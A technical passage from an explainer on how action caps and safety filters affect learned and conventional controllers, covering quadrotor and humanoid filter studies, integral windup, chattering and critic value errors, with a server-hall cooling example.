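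Jun and Joa avoid the smoothness assumption by comparing probability distributions. They show that the loss is at most √2·γ·ε·√δ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest gap between Q(s, a) and V(s), and δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between executed and proposed actions. With γ = 0.99, the number multiplying ε√δ is about 14,000. The bound also requires a finite δ, which rules out ordinary clipping of a randomized policy. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) show that when a policy draws motor torques from a bell curve, clipping moves all the probability beyond the limit onto the limit itself. The original bell curve gives that exact value zero probability, so δ is infinite.

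These limits on the loss are therefore little help in predicting its size under a particular bound. The exact formula shows that the loss depends on how often the bound acts, how much each correction adds to it, and which states the plant reaches as a result.

### Adding a filter to a trained quadrotor

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared policies trained with a safety filter to policies that had one added only after training. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train policies to fly a small Crazyflie quadrotor, first in simulation. The policy observed 12 quantities, including position, speed and tilt, and set the thrust of four rotors 50 times a second. The task was to follow a figure-eight for five seconds. Each step earned between 0 and 1 depending on the distance from the path, so the highest possible return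 was 250. The allowed space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure-eight, so the filter had to intervene if the quadrotor followed the path exactly.

The researchers trained some policies in the standard way, without a filter, and applied a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each step that violated a constraint. They trained the others with a predictive safety filter, penalized each correction in proportion to the square of its size, and started every episode in a state that the filter could keep safe. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The input rate of change in the table measures how abruptly the commands varied with the filter on.

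| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input rate of change | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Standard, penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Standard, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Standard, penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Behind filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
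| Behind filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Behind filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Behind filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter only after training reduced the return of the standard policy without a penalty by about a tenth, from 222.1 to 200.2. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the filter doesn't allow the full figure-eight. But the best policy trained with the filter earned 214.1 under the same constraints, so about 14 of the 22 points were avoidable. Training with the filter may not account for all 14, since starting in safe states also improved the return. Returns varied by roughly 14 to 17 points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

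The policies differed more clearly in their commands. The standard policy without a penalty gave the most abrupt commands, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute to chattering between the policy and the filter. Abruptness also varied widely, with a standard deviation as large as its average.

During testing, every policy violated constraints with the filter off, and none did with it on. Without the filter, two of the policies that had trained with it could hardly fly the path, and the return of one fell from 212.6 to 11.2. These two had been penalized only lightly for corrections during training and had come to depend on the filter. With a correction weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the results varied much more without it. Removing a bound that was used in training can therefore do far more damage than adding a new one.

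In the paper's tests of the separate changes, policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts also reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times faster than standard policies, but each training step took about five times as long with all three changes.

The real flights followed a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. Over five flights each, the standard policy without a penalty averaged 263.5 and the best policy trained behind the filter averaged 316.1, a gain of 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the real filter had to be more cautious because its model was less accurate, which took the quadrotor further from what the standard policy had experienced.

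But a standard policy with a penalty of 1 averaged 311.7 in the real flights, even though it had never trained behind the filter. Its commands were also the smoothest, at 143.8 on the same measure, compared with 237.3 without a penalty and 199.9 for the policy with the highest return. A policy can evidently work well with an unfamiliar filter if its training has discouraged it from approaching the limits. This is useful only when the designer knows during training where the limits will be. Nobody could have trained the hall's policy with a penalty for exceeding its cap, because an operator thought of the cap only later.

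### Experience of the filter and information about it

A policy may do badly behind a filter because it never trained with the filter's corrections, or because its inputs don't show where the constraint is. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations separately on TWIST2 and SONIC, two learned controllers that make a humanoid robot follow a reference motion. A barrier-function filter corrected the joint torques to keep the robot's body away from obstacles.

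In one simulated run, the filter corrected the torso, and the robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which it didn't do with the filter off. While the robot was regaining its balance, one hand reached a second constraint, so the filter corrected the recovery too. The raised knee also caused a problem for the filter, whose calculations depend on which parts of the robot touch the ground.

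In a thought experiment from the paper, a ball lies just to the left or just to the right of the hand's path. If the policy's inputs don't include the ball, it proposes the same movement in both cases until the filter first intervenes. Penalizing corrections during training doesn't solve this, because the policy can't distinguish the two scenes.

Mohnot and colleagues trained both controllers further in five ways and tested every resulting controller with the filter on. The constraint information consisted of the distance to the nearest constraint, how fast the robot was approaching it, and which changes of action would lead away from it. The policy also received a short history of this information and of past corrections. Violations were still possible with the filter on, because it could relax a constraint when no action satisfied all of them.

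| Further training | TWIST2: time in violation | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: time in violation | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 23.75% | 4.08 cm | 20.45% | 7.11 cm |
| With filter | 19.31% | 3.77 cm | 14.20% | 12.63 cm |
| With filter and penalties | 15.48% | 5.45 cm | 13.38% | 13.57 cm |
| With filter and constraint information | 5.01% | 3.54 cm | 12.40% | 12.53 cm |
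| With filter, penalties and information | 1.71% | 4.33 cm | 11.27% | 13.07 cm |

For TWIST2, training with the filter made only a modest difference, while giving the policy information about the constraint removed most of the remaining violations without worsening tracking. This agrees with the two-valve loop, where the policy could have corrected the error but lacked the input needed to detect it. For SONIC, training with the filter produced most of the improvement, and information about the constraint added less. SONIC also followed the reference much less closely after any training with the filter. Mohnot and colleagues suspect this is because SONIC doesn't observe its position in the room, but they didn't test this.

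A real Unitree G1 humanoid then reached towards a basketball ten times with each controller. With the TWIST2 version trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently in five of the ten trials that an operator had to stop it, and it spent 47 per cent of the time in violation. The version with the filter, penalties and information finished all ten trials, with 8 per cent of the time in violation. Both SONIC versions finished every trial. Time in violation fell from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent, but the average tracking error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. How badly a filter added after training disrupts a frozen policy therefore depends a great deal on the policy.

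### Weakened actuators

Motors and valves can also lose strength gradually. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) simulated robot arms whose motors were hot, overloaded or short of voltage. The executed commands were weaker and noisier than the ones the policies proposed. All the policies were frozen, and most had learned by imitation. GR00T N1.5 lifted a cube in every trial with cool motors, in 40 per cent of trials with hot motors, and in 13 per cent with overloaded motors.

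Their remedy adds a small network between the unchanged policy and the motors. The network reads each motor's temperature, current and voltage and adjusts the proposed action, usually so that the weakened motor produces roughly the intended movement. This raised the average success rate over seven kinds of stress for all 18 combinations of policy and task they tried. The largest average gain was 44.8 percentage points, for GR00T N1.5 lifting the cube. Success fell in some individual conditions, such as from 45 to 40 per cent for a simple imitation policy under low voltage.

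Training under varied conditions helped much less than the added network. For one policy, the network gained 18.3 points on average, while randomizing the simulated dynamics during training gained nothing and a method that infers the dynamics from recent history lost 4.3 points. The only alternative that came close, an adaptive controller that could compare each command with the simulator's actual response, gained 15.5 points. Here too, the successful methods had direct information about what happened to the proposed action.

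The network learned from an assumed relationship between, for example, temperature and lost strength. When Sagar and Senanayake changed that relationship, success with the network averaged 31.8 per cent, compared with 25.6 for the frozen policy alone and 30.6 for simply inverting the assumed relationship. The 95 per cent intervals for the network's gains over both alternatives include zero. On a real arm, the network raised successful lifts from 15 to 17 out of 20 with a hot shoulder joint, and from 14 to 17 with the wrist hot as well. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small.

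The method suits a weakened actuator better than a capped one. If a valve moves only half as far as commanded, doubling the command from 0.3 to 0.6 gives the intended opening. This works until the command reaches its maximum. If the valve is instead capped at 0.4, commands of 0.8 and 1.0 both give 0.4, so any compensation has to come from the rest of the plant.

### When a bound is harmless or helpful

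Many bounds don't reduce performance. If the policy never proposes more than 0.8 in the states it visits, a cap of 0.9 changes no actions, and every term in the performance-difference formula is zero. A bound that acts briefly may cause only delay. In the drifting plant with u limited to between −1 and 1, x took five steps instead of two to fall below 0.2, but it stayed between 0 and 3, the range it would have crossed without the limit. Some filters are designed to limit the disruption. One that only brakes a robot along its intended path keeps the robot close to familiar states, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* notes, but can't steer it around an obstacle.

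A bound improves the return if the executed actions are better than the proposed ones, which is most likely when the policy is already performing badly. Suppose the drifting plant has a badly tuned policy, u = −2.5x. Without a bound, x′ = −1.3x, so from 3 the plant swings to −3.9, then to 5.07, and the swings keep growing. Limiting u to between −1 and 1 brings x down from 3 and then keeps it within about 0.52 of zero, though it still oscillates.

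In a more realistic case, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained diabetes controllers with eight algorithms designed to respect safety constraints, then tested them on new simulated patients. Policies that had satisfied the constraints in training often broke them with the new patients. A shield added only at the test stage used a learned model of each patient's response to block unsafe actions. For two of the stronger algorithms, it increased the time that blood glucose spent in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent. The policies were already operating outside their training conditions, so the shield had less good behaviour to disrupt.

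Held and colleagues used a bound to limit the harm a robot could do while it adapted to a new environment. Their policy was still learning, so it wasn't frozen, but their setup is relevant to operators' caps. A PR2 robot had to swirl a cup of almonds without spilling them. The software clipped its joint torques to a low limit at first, raised the limit as the robot tilted the cup less often, and could lower it again. In five repetitions of about eight minutes each, the robot spilled 7.8 almonds on average, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. During earlier training in simulation, Held and colleagues had also varied the limit and given its current value to the policy as an input.

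## Saturation, windup and chattering at the bound

If an operator caps the first valve at 0.4 and the hall stays warm, the policy may keep proposing more than 0.4 for hours. The log of executed actions then shows only *saturation*, the condition in which an action component sits at its bound. In the log of proposed actions, a proposal that stays near 0.8 while the hall is warm and drops below 0.4 once the hall has cooled is a steady response to the state. If the proposal instead climbs at constant temperature and stays above 0.4 even after the hall has become too cold, that is a sign of *windup*, the growth of a controller's internal state during saturation. Near a temperature limit, the logs may instead show chattering between the policy's action and a filter's correction.

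### Steady proposals beyond the bound

A steady proposal beyond the bound is often harmless, because the best allowed action is often at the bound. In the drifting plant, where u must stay between −1 and 1, a proposal of −3 becomes −1, which brings the plant back as fast as the limit allows. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes the same situation in controllers that search for a plant's best operating point, where the plant can settle at its optimum even though the command before clipping is not optimal.

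The amount by which a proposed action exceeds its limit makes no difference to the plant under clipping, but it can under projection. For example, with the pump limit u1 + u2 ≤ 1, projection changes the proposal (0.9, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0.7) to (0.65, 0.35), so a larger proposed opening for the first valve reduces the second valve's opening.

Even when the proposal is harmless, the first valve stops responding to temperature while it sits at its cap. Its opening is the same at 27 °C as at 29 °C, and only the second valve still responds. Control engineers say that the first valve's loop is open.

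### How an integral controller winds up

Proportional control reacts only to the present error, which is why the two-valve loop with a capped valve settled at 0.38 instead of 0.5. A *proportional-integral* (PI) controller adds a running total of past errors:

u = k_p·e + k_i·I

next I = I + e

Here e is the target minus the measurement, k_p and k_i are fixed gains, and the plant receives clip(u, u_min, u_max). Normally the integral I changes until the error is gone. If a bound keeps the plant from reaching its target, the error remains and I keeps growing.

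Suppose k_i is 0.1, the cap is 1, and the error stays at 1 for 50 steps. The integral term k_i·I rises by 0.1 per step, reaching the cap after 10 steps and ending at 5. If the error then reverses to −1, the integral term alone takes 40 steps to fall back to the cap. With five-minute steps, this would keep a valve fully open for more than three hours after the plant had passed its target. A proportional gain of 1 would shorten the delay to 30 steps, because the proportional term would subtract 1 from the command.

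Windup is the most frequently documented fault of integral control in buildings, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026). It can occur whenever equipment is off on a schedule but its controller keeps accumulating errors. The review's preferred remedy is to disable the controller during those hours. This doesn't suit an operator's cap on a valve, because the controller still has to run the other valves.

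*Back-calculation* corrects the running total instead. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, write it in a form that, for a time step of 1, becomes

next I = I + e + (executed action − u) / T

The last term is zero while the command is within its bounds. When the command exceeds them, the term removes a fixed fraction of the excess at each step, which is one fifth for k_i = 0.1 and T = 0.5. In the example, the excess stops growing at 0.5, where the correction removes as much per step as the error adds. After the error reverses, the command is back below the cap in 4 steps instead of 40.

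A smaller T speeds recovery, but if k_p is large, it can also make the valve start closing well before the plant reaches its target. This happens when the proportional part of a sudden error exceeds the cap by itself and the correction drives I far below zero.

Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, used an actor-critic method to learn the PID gains, including the strength of the back-calculation. The learner can tune that strength only if the command sometimes exceeds the limits. Otherwise the strength has no effect on the action and would stay at its initial value. They therefore changed the target to 3 instead of 1.5 in some episodes.

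Simpler remedies limit the integral or stop adding to it during saturation. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) mentions limits of 50 to 80 per cent of the actuator's capacity. Both remedies require knowing the bound. Back-calculation requires the executed action, which the software can measure or compute from a copy of the actuator's limits. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends using the copy because it saves a measurement. But if the copy contains only a valve's range of 0 to 1 and an operator has capped the valve at 0.4, the computed action will be wrong whenever the controller requests more than 0.4.

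### Learned policies that can wind up

A *memoryless* policy can't wind up, because it computes its action from the current observation alone. It proposes the same action for a given observation no matter how long the cap has been active, so its proposal falls below the cap once the plant returns to a state that requires less.

Windup can still occur elsewhere in the system. If a memoryless policy outputs a temperature setpoint for a PI loop in the building's software, that loop can wind up when its valve is capped. Sarhadi also points out that plants with slow or unstable dynamics can show similar behaviour under a controller with no integral. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle whose rudder was limited to 20 degrees and 30 degrees per second, every controller without a correction became unstable. A controller with no integral remained stable when its command included a correction for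 the difference between the commanded and actual rudder angles.

Some learned policies take a running total of the error as an input. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds this input because learned controllers often leave a small constant error. If the two-valve loop has such a policy and an operator caps u1 at 0.3 and u2 at 0.5, the cooling can't rise above 0.4. The total then grows by at least 0.1 per step and reaches about 29 after a day of five-minute steps. A PI controller responds in proportion to the total, but a neural network's response is hard to predict because its training may not have included such a large value. Ordinary software computes the total before passing it to the network, so an engineer can correct it by back-calculation without retraining. The training would not have covered the corrected totals either,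 but they would stay small.

Other policies output a change to the command. If the software adds each change to the previous unclipped command, fifty changes of 0.1 produce a command of 5, as in the PI example. For controllers that act in discrete steps, *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* gives the simple fix of adding each change to the measured, saturated input. A change of −0.1 then moves the valve from 1 to 0.9 immediately. If the software instead clips its stored command to the valve's normal range, the command stops at 1 while the operator's cap holds the valve at 0.4. The policy then needs six steps of −0.1 to bring the command back to the cap.

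Policies with recurrent memory, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, can also wind up, as can policies that take their own past proposals as inputs. The second arrangement is common. The walking robots in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) observe their previous raw action, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) includes past actions in the controller's state. Suppose training has produced a policy that behaves like

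u = 0.9 × (previous action) + 0.5e

With an error of 1 and a cap of 1, u climbs towards 5 if the *proposed* action is fed back. When the error reverses to −1, the next proposals are 4, 3.1, 2.29, 1.56 and 0.90, so the valve starts to close only on the fifth step, when the proposal falls below the cap. If the *executed* action is fed back instead, u stays at 1.4, and the first proposal after the reversal is 0.4.

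This seems to favour feeding back the executed action, but doing so may give a frozen policy an unfamiliar input. If the policy was trained without a bound, its proposed and executed actions were always equal, so it rarely saw a large, lasting error together with a small previous action. *Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared feeding back issued and executed actions in DreamerV3, a learned controller that updates an internal state from the previous action and the new observation. The two actions differed because commands were delayed or lost, and there was no clipping. With the network frozen, feeding back the executed action raised the average return by 13 per cent of its normal level under random delays, 18 per cent when commands were lost and 19 per cent when they arrived out of order. It made little difference under a fixed delay of one or two steps. Networks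 trained on executed actions benefited, but those trained on issued commands did not benefit consistently. The gain also shrank if the information about the executed action arrived one or two steps late.

Mohnot and colleagues fed the executed action back to their humanoid controllers, though none of their tests isolated the effect of that choice. *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) gave a recurrent network a direct signal of saturation and included the actuator's limits in its training, and the network's compensation became smoother. So there is reasonable evidence for giving a policy with memory the action the plant received, if it was also trained with that information.

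### Drift of the action mean during training

*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (Williams, Schlossman and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of windup in the policy's parameters. During training, many policies sample actions from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's output. Clipping turns samples beyond the limit into actions at the limit, so they earn the same rewards. If those rewards are good, training can push the mean well past the limit. With a limit of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, half the samples fall below the limit when the mean is 1, but only about one in 740 does when the mean is 1.6. The learner then almost never tries a smaller action, so it has little chance to discover that one would be better.

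Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective for actions scaled to between −1 and 1:

penalty = c · max(|mean| − 0.9, 0)²

The training software doubles c when the average of the squared term is well above 0.01 and halves it when the average is well below. A mean of exactly 1 gives a squared term of 0.01, so the policy can still use the full range.

Williams and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated space shuttle that had to glide as far north as possible and finish at a given height, speed and angle. They evaluated each policy from 1,000 varied starting points. With the penalty, the average return was 34.67 and the shuttle always met the final conditions, compared with a return of 28.65 and seven misses without it. The mean of the policy trained without the penalty drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never returned. This fits their account well, but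 each version appears to have been trained only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

A PI controller's integral term unwinds as errors of the opposite sign accumulate, whereas a drifted policy mean recovers only through further training. In a frozen memoryless policy, the drift causes no delay after the state changes, but the policy may command the limit in states where it should not. This penalty, like the one for violations in the quadrotor study, works only for limits that the designer knows during training.

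### Chattering

Chattering can occur even when the policy has no memory, because each action changes the plant's state, which determines whether the filter intervenes at the next step. Suppose a cart moves by u at each step and must not pass 1, and the policy always proposes 0.3. From 0.8, this would take the cart to 1.1, so a filter substitutes a fallback action of −0.3 and the cart moves back to 0.5. The filter then allows 0.3, which returns the cart to 0.8, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

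Projection would avoid the problem here by executing 0.2 and then 0, leaving the cart at rest at the limit. With a heavier vehicle, a filter that acts late has to brake hard and may push the vehicle backwards, after which the policy approaches the limit again. In Mohnot and colleagues' work with a humanoid robot, the target for the robot's hand was inside a forbidden region. The filter kept the hand out, and the remaining error made the policy reach forward again. In the real-robot trials with TWIST2, the joint commands changed by an average of 0.89 radians per step with the controller trained without the filter and 0.38 with the controller adapted to it. For SONIC, the two figures were almost the same.

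In their 2023 study of predictive safety filters, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by dividing each change in the executed input by the time step, then taking the square root of the sum of squares over the run. They also counted the corrections and recorded the largest. A standard predictive filter minimizes only the correction to the next action, so it may make no correction until the plant is close to the limit and then make a large one.

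Their filter penalizes predicted future corrections as well as the current one. It simulates the policy on a model of the plant for M steps, then searches for a safe plan that stays close to the simulated actions over all those steps. Each correction has 0.85 times the weight of the one before it. With M = 1, this is the standard filter. A larger M makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

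The simulations used a cart balancing a pole, with one conventional controller and two learned ones, trained with PPO and SAC. The longer horizon reduced the measure of chattering by up to 73 per cent and the largest correction by up to 52 per cent. The standard filter chattered even though its model was very accurate, so model error was not the main cause.

The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie quadrotor from side to side along a path that went beyond its position limits, five times with each filter. The controller was conventional, so the test shows how the filter behaves but involves no learned policy.

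| Filter | Input rate of change (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Corrected steps out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| Standard, M = 1 | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Standard, with a penalty on input changes | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

With M = 10, the oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more than twice as often as the standard one, but its corrections were smaller in total, so counting interventions alone would have made the better filter look worse. Penalizing every input change also reduced chattering, but in simulation it altered rapid movements that were safe. Extending the horizon to M = 10 made each calculation in the simulation take about 60 per cent longer. It also requires the filter to run the policy on its model, which is possible when the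 policy is a neural network but not when it is a human operator.

The later quadrotor and humanoid studies already described trained the policy to work with the filter. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) tunes a controller and its filter together, so far only for linear plants and controllers. In simulated obstacle avoidance, this removed resting points where the filtered plant would otherwise have got stuck.

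Other researchers have changed the filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter over whole episodes, and it learns to start correcting before the plant reaches the limit. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) adds memory to a barrier-function filter. Two standard barrier filters kept the plant safe in only 64 per cent of runs, and the total change in their commands was about 2,190. One version with memory and a small safety margin reduced this total to 46.7 but still broke the limit in 8 per cent of runs. Another version was safe in every run. Smooth commands alone are not evidence that a filter is working, because an arrangement that smoothed the command outside the safety condition had no chattering but was never safe.

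### When the operator lifts the bound

Suppose a single valve controls the cooling y through

y′ = 0.8y + 0.2u

and the target is 0.5. An operator caps u at 0.3 for 100 steps, so y settles at 0.3, and then lifts the cap. The table compares a memoryless policy, u = 0.5 + 2(0.5 − y), with an integral controller that changes its command by 0.1 times the error at each step. The two corrected versions remove a fifth of the excess per step.

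| Controller | Command when the cap is lifted | First opening afterwards | Highest y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Integral, no correction | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Integral, corrected using the valve's normal range | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Integral, corrected using the executed opening | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The memoryless policy opens the valve suddenly from 0.3 to 0.9. Its next proposals fall to 0.66 and 0.56, however, and y rises to the target without passing it. The uncorrected integral controller holds the valve fully open for 35 steps, almost three hours in the server hall, and y reaches twice its target. Correcting for the valve's normal range helps only slightly, because the command can still climb to 1.1 under a cap of 0.3. Using the executed opening instead nearly eliminates both the jump and the overshoot.

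A real policy may behave less well than the memoryless one in the table. After hours under a cap, the hall may be in a state unfamiliar to the policy, and lifting the cap lets the policy's proposal take effect in full. Lifting the cap can also affect other controls. Suppose the policy proposes (0.9, 0.6) while an operator caps the first valve at 0.4. The executed action is (0.4, 0.6), which uses all the shared pump can supply. Without the cap, the proposal exceeds the pump limit by 0.5 and projection changes it to (0.65, 0.35), so lifting the cap on the first valve closes the second by almost half.

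An operator can avoid a sudden jump by raising the cap in small steps and watching the plant after each one. Limiting how fast the valve may move has a similar effect, but an engineer should test such a limit with the policy first. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that smoothing a trained policy's output makes the system respond differently than it did in training, which can cause abnormal behaviour. A controller with memory can also wind up against the speed limit. Sarhadi cites two accidents involving Saab's Gripen fighter among the failures linked to actuators that reached their maximum speed. Feeding the measured valve position back to the controller accounts for both the speed limit and the operator's cap.

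## Value estimates when proposed and executed actions differ

A critic trained before an operator imposes an action limit still predicts returns as if the limit didn't exist. Suppose a plant earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9. The true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which a well-trained critic outputs. If the limit then halves the reward at each step, the true value drops to 5, but the critic still outputs 10 until further training corrects it.

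Giving an action-value critic the executed action removes only a little of this error. Suppose the plant is a single valve whose reward equals its opening, the discount factor is 0.9, and the policy always proposes 1. With a cap of 0.5, the true value is 5, but the critic's value for the executed action is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, because Q is calculated as if the policy's proposed actions reach the plant unchanged from the next step on.

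The old estimate is usually too high because training moves a policy towards actions with high returns, so changing those actions tends to lower the return. If the policy was the best possible one without the bound, its old value can't be too low, because any behaviour possible under the bound was also possible without it. The old estimate can be too low for a poor policy. For example, the badly tuned policy for the drifting plant caused growing swings until a limit on its action contained them, so a critic trained without the limit would have underestimated the return with it.

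A frozen actor chooses actions without using its critic, so the error in the value estimates doesn't affect its actions. The error matters for a controller that chooses actions by their predicted values, such as the one Luo and colleagues used, and for any policy that is still learning.

### The temporal-difference error as a warning

The usual critic update moves a value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the gap between the two the *temporal-difference error*:

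r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

In the example, the error at the first step under the cap is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −0.5. This is a tenth of the true gap, because 9 of the 9.5 in the target still comes from the old value. If the critic doesn't learn, the error is −0.5 at every step, and the discounted sum of these errors is −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, which is the whole gap.

If the critic does learn, the gap closes slowly. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds a tenth of the error to the estimate. At a discount factor of 0.9, the gap therefore shrinks by 1 per cent per step and takes 69 steps to halve, which is almost six hours with five-minute steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, halving the gap takes 2.4 days, so a cap that lasts an afternoon would end long before the critic adjusted to it.

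The error can reveal a bound much sooner than this. Suppose the errors are independent and normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 36 errors then has a standard error of about 0.17, so an average of −0.5 after three hours is three standard errors below zero. Real errors are likely to be correlated, for example because the weather changes slowly, and detection would then take longer. A frozen copy of the critic is better for monitoring, because a critic that keeps learning gradually removes the signal.

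*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that two common definitions of the temporal-difference error can give different values in deep networks. An alarm threshold chosen with one definition may therefore not suit the other.

A fouled coil, a drifting sensor or a change in the energy price used in the reward could also produce an error of −0.5. If the log shows that the proposed and executed actions were always the same, the cause isn't a bound on the action. If they differed, an accurate action-value critic can help to separate the causes:

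r + γV(next state) − Q(proposed) = [r + γV(next state) − Q(executed)] + [Q(executed) − Q(proposed)]

For the capped valve, the first bracket is 0.5 + 9 − 9.5 = 0 and the second is 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, so the change of action explains the whole error. If a fault halves the reward while the valve still opens to 1, the first bracket is −0.5 and the second is zero. This test works only if the critic was trained on similar states and actions. If a cap lets the hall warm to 29 °C, the critic may badly overestimate the value of that unfamiliar state, so the error may look normal while the hall overheats.

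### What to record when learning continues

A learner that stores its experience usually records the state, an action, the reward and the next state. When a bound changes the action, the designer has to choose whether to record the proposed action or the executed one.

If the record contains the *proposed* action, the critic learns the value of commanding an action while the bound is in place, which is its value in the filtered MDP. With the valve capped at 0.5, commands of 0.5 and 1 are both worth 5, and a single command of 0.3 is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8. The target should use the policy's unfiltered next proposal, because the critic's value already includes the effect of the cap. When the operator lifts the cap, a command of 1 becomes worth 10, but its reward in the old records is still 0.5. More generally, changing a cap makes a record misleading if its proposed action exceeds the lower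 of the old and new caps.

If the record contains the *executed* action, the critic learns the value of actually moving the valve to a given opening. The target must then also apply the filter to the next action. Suppose it doesn't, and the critic is a table that still holds the old value of 10 for an opening of 1. No new record has an opening of 1, so nothing corrects that entry, and the value for 0.5 stays at 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. This value is correct for a policy that runs without the cap from the next step onward, but not for the capped policy that is running.

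Records of executed actions remain valid when the cap changes, as long as the plant and reward otherwise stay the same. For example, an opening of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.5 under any cap that allows it. The critic's values still need updating because they depend on future actions. The records also contain no openings that the old cap prevented.

The learner must know the bound to filter the next action. If a building's software reports valve positions but not the operator's caps, the learner can't filter a new proposal. It could use the next executed action from the log, as the Sarsa algorithm does, but that action came from the policy and cap in force at the time.

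A record can also contain both the proposed and the executed action, which lets the designer identify the records that a bound affected. The meaning of the critic's value still depends on which action the critic takes as input.

| Action in the record | What the critic's value means | Next action in the target | If the bound moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Return from commanding the action under the bound | Unfiltered | Some records become misleading |
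| Executed | Return from applying the action | Filtered | Records stay true, but values change and some actions have no data |
| Both | Depends on the critic's input | Must match the critic's input | The learner can identify affected records |

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a critic trained on proposed actions is generally inconsistent, because the recorded next state came from a different action. This objection holds if the critic is meant to estimate the value of executing an action, but a critic that estimates the value of proposing one is consistent as long as the bound stays the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable state values are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the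 policy. The case for recording executed actions is therefore stronger when the bound can change.

Rescaling needs more care than clipping or projection because applying it again changes an action that is already allowed, whereas clipping and projection leave such an action unchanged. Suppose the software caps a valve's opening at 0.4 by multiplying every command by 0.4. A command of 0.8 opens the valve to 0.32, but if the policy later proposes 0.32, the valve opens to only 0.13. Krasowski and colleagues therefore record the action before rescaling. A designer who records valve openings instead has to convert every action to an opening before giving it to the critic, including the next action in the target.

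### On-policy and off-policy learners

On-policy methods such as PPO learn from actions drawn from the current policy and need new data after each update. Off-policy methods such as SAC can also learn from data collected by older policies or other controllers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

PPO compares the probability of each recorded action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data. These probabilities describe proposals, so the recorded action has to be the one the policy drew. Suppose the policy draws the first valve's opening from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. In the basic policy-gradient method, the update to the mean is proportional to

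advantage × (action − 0.8)/0.2²

The *advantage* is how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient with respect to the mean is the advantage multiplied by (proposed action − mean) / variance. This fraction averages zero over the policy's proposals, so an error that lowers every advantage by the same amount adds noise but doesn't shift the mean on average.

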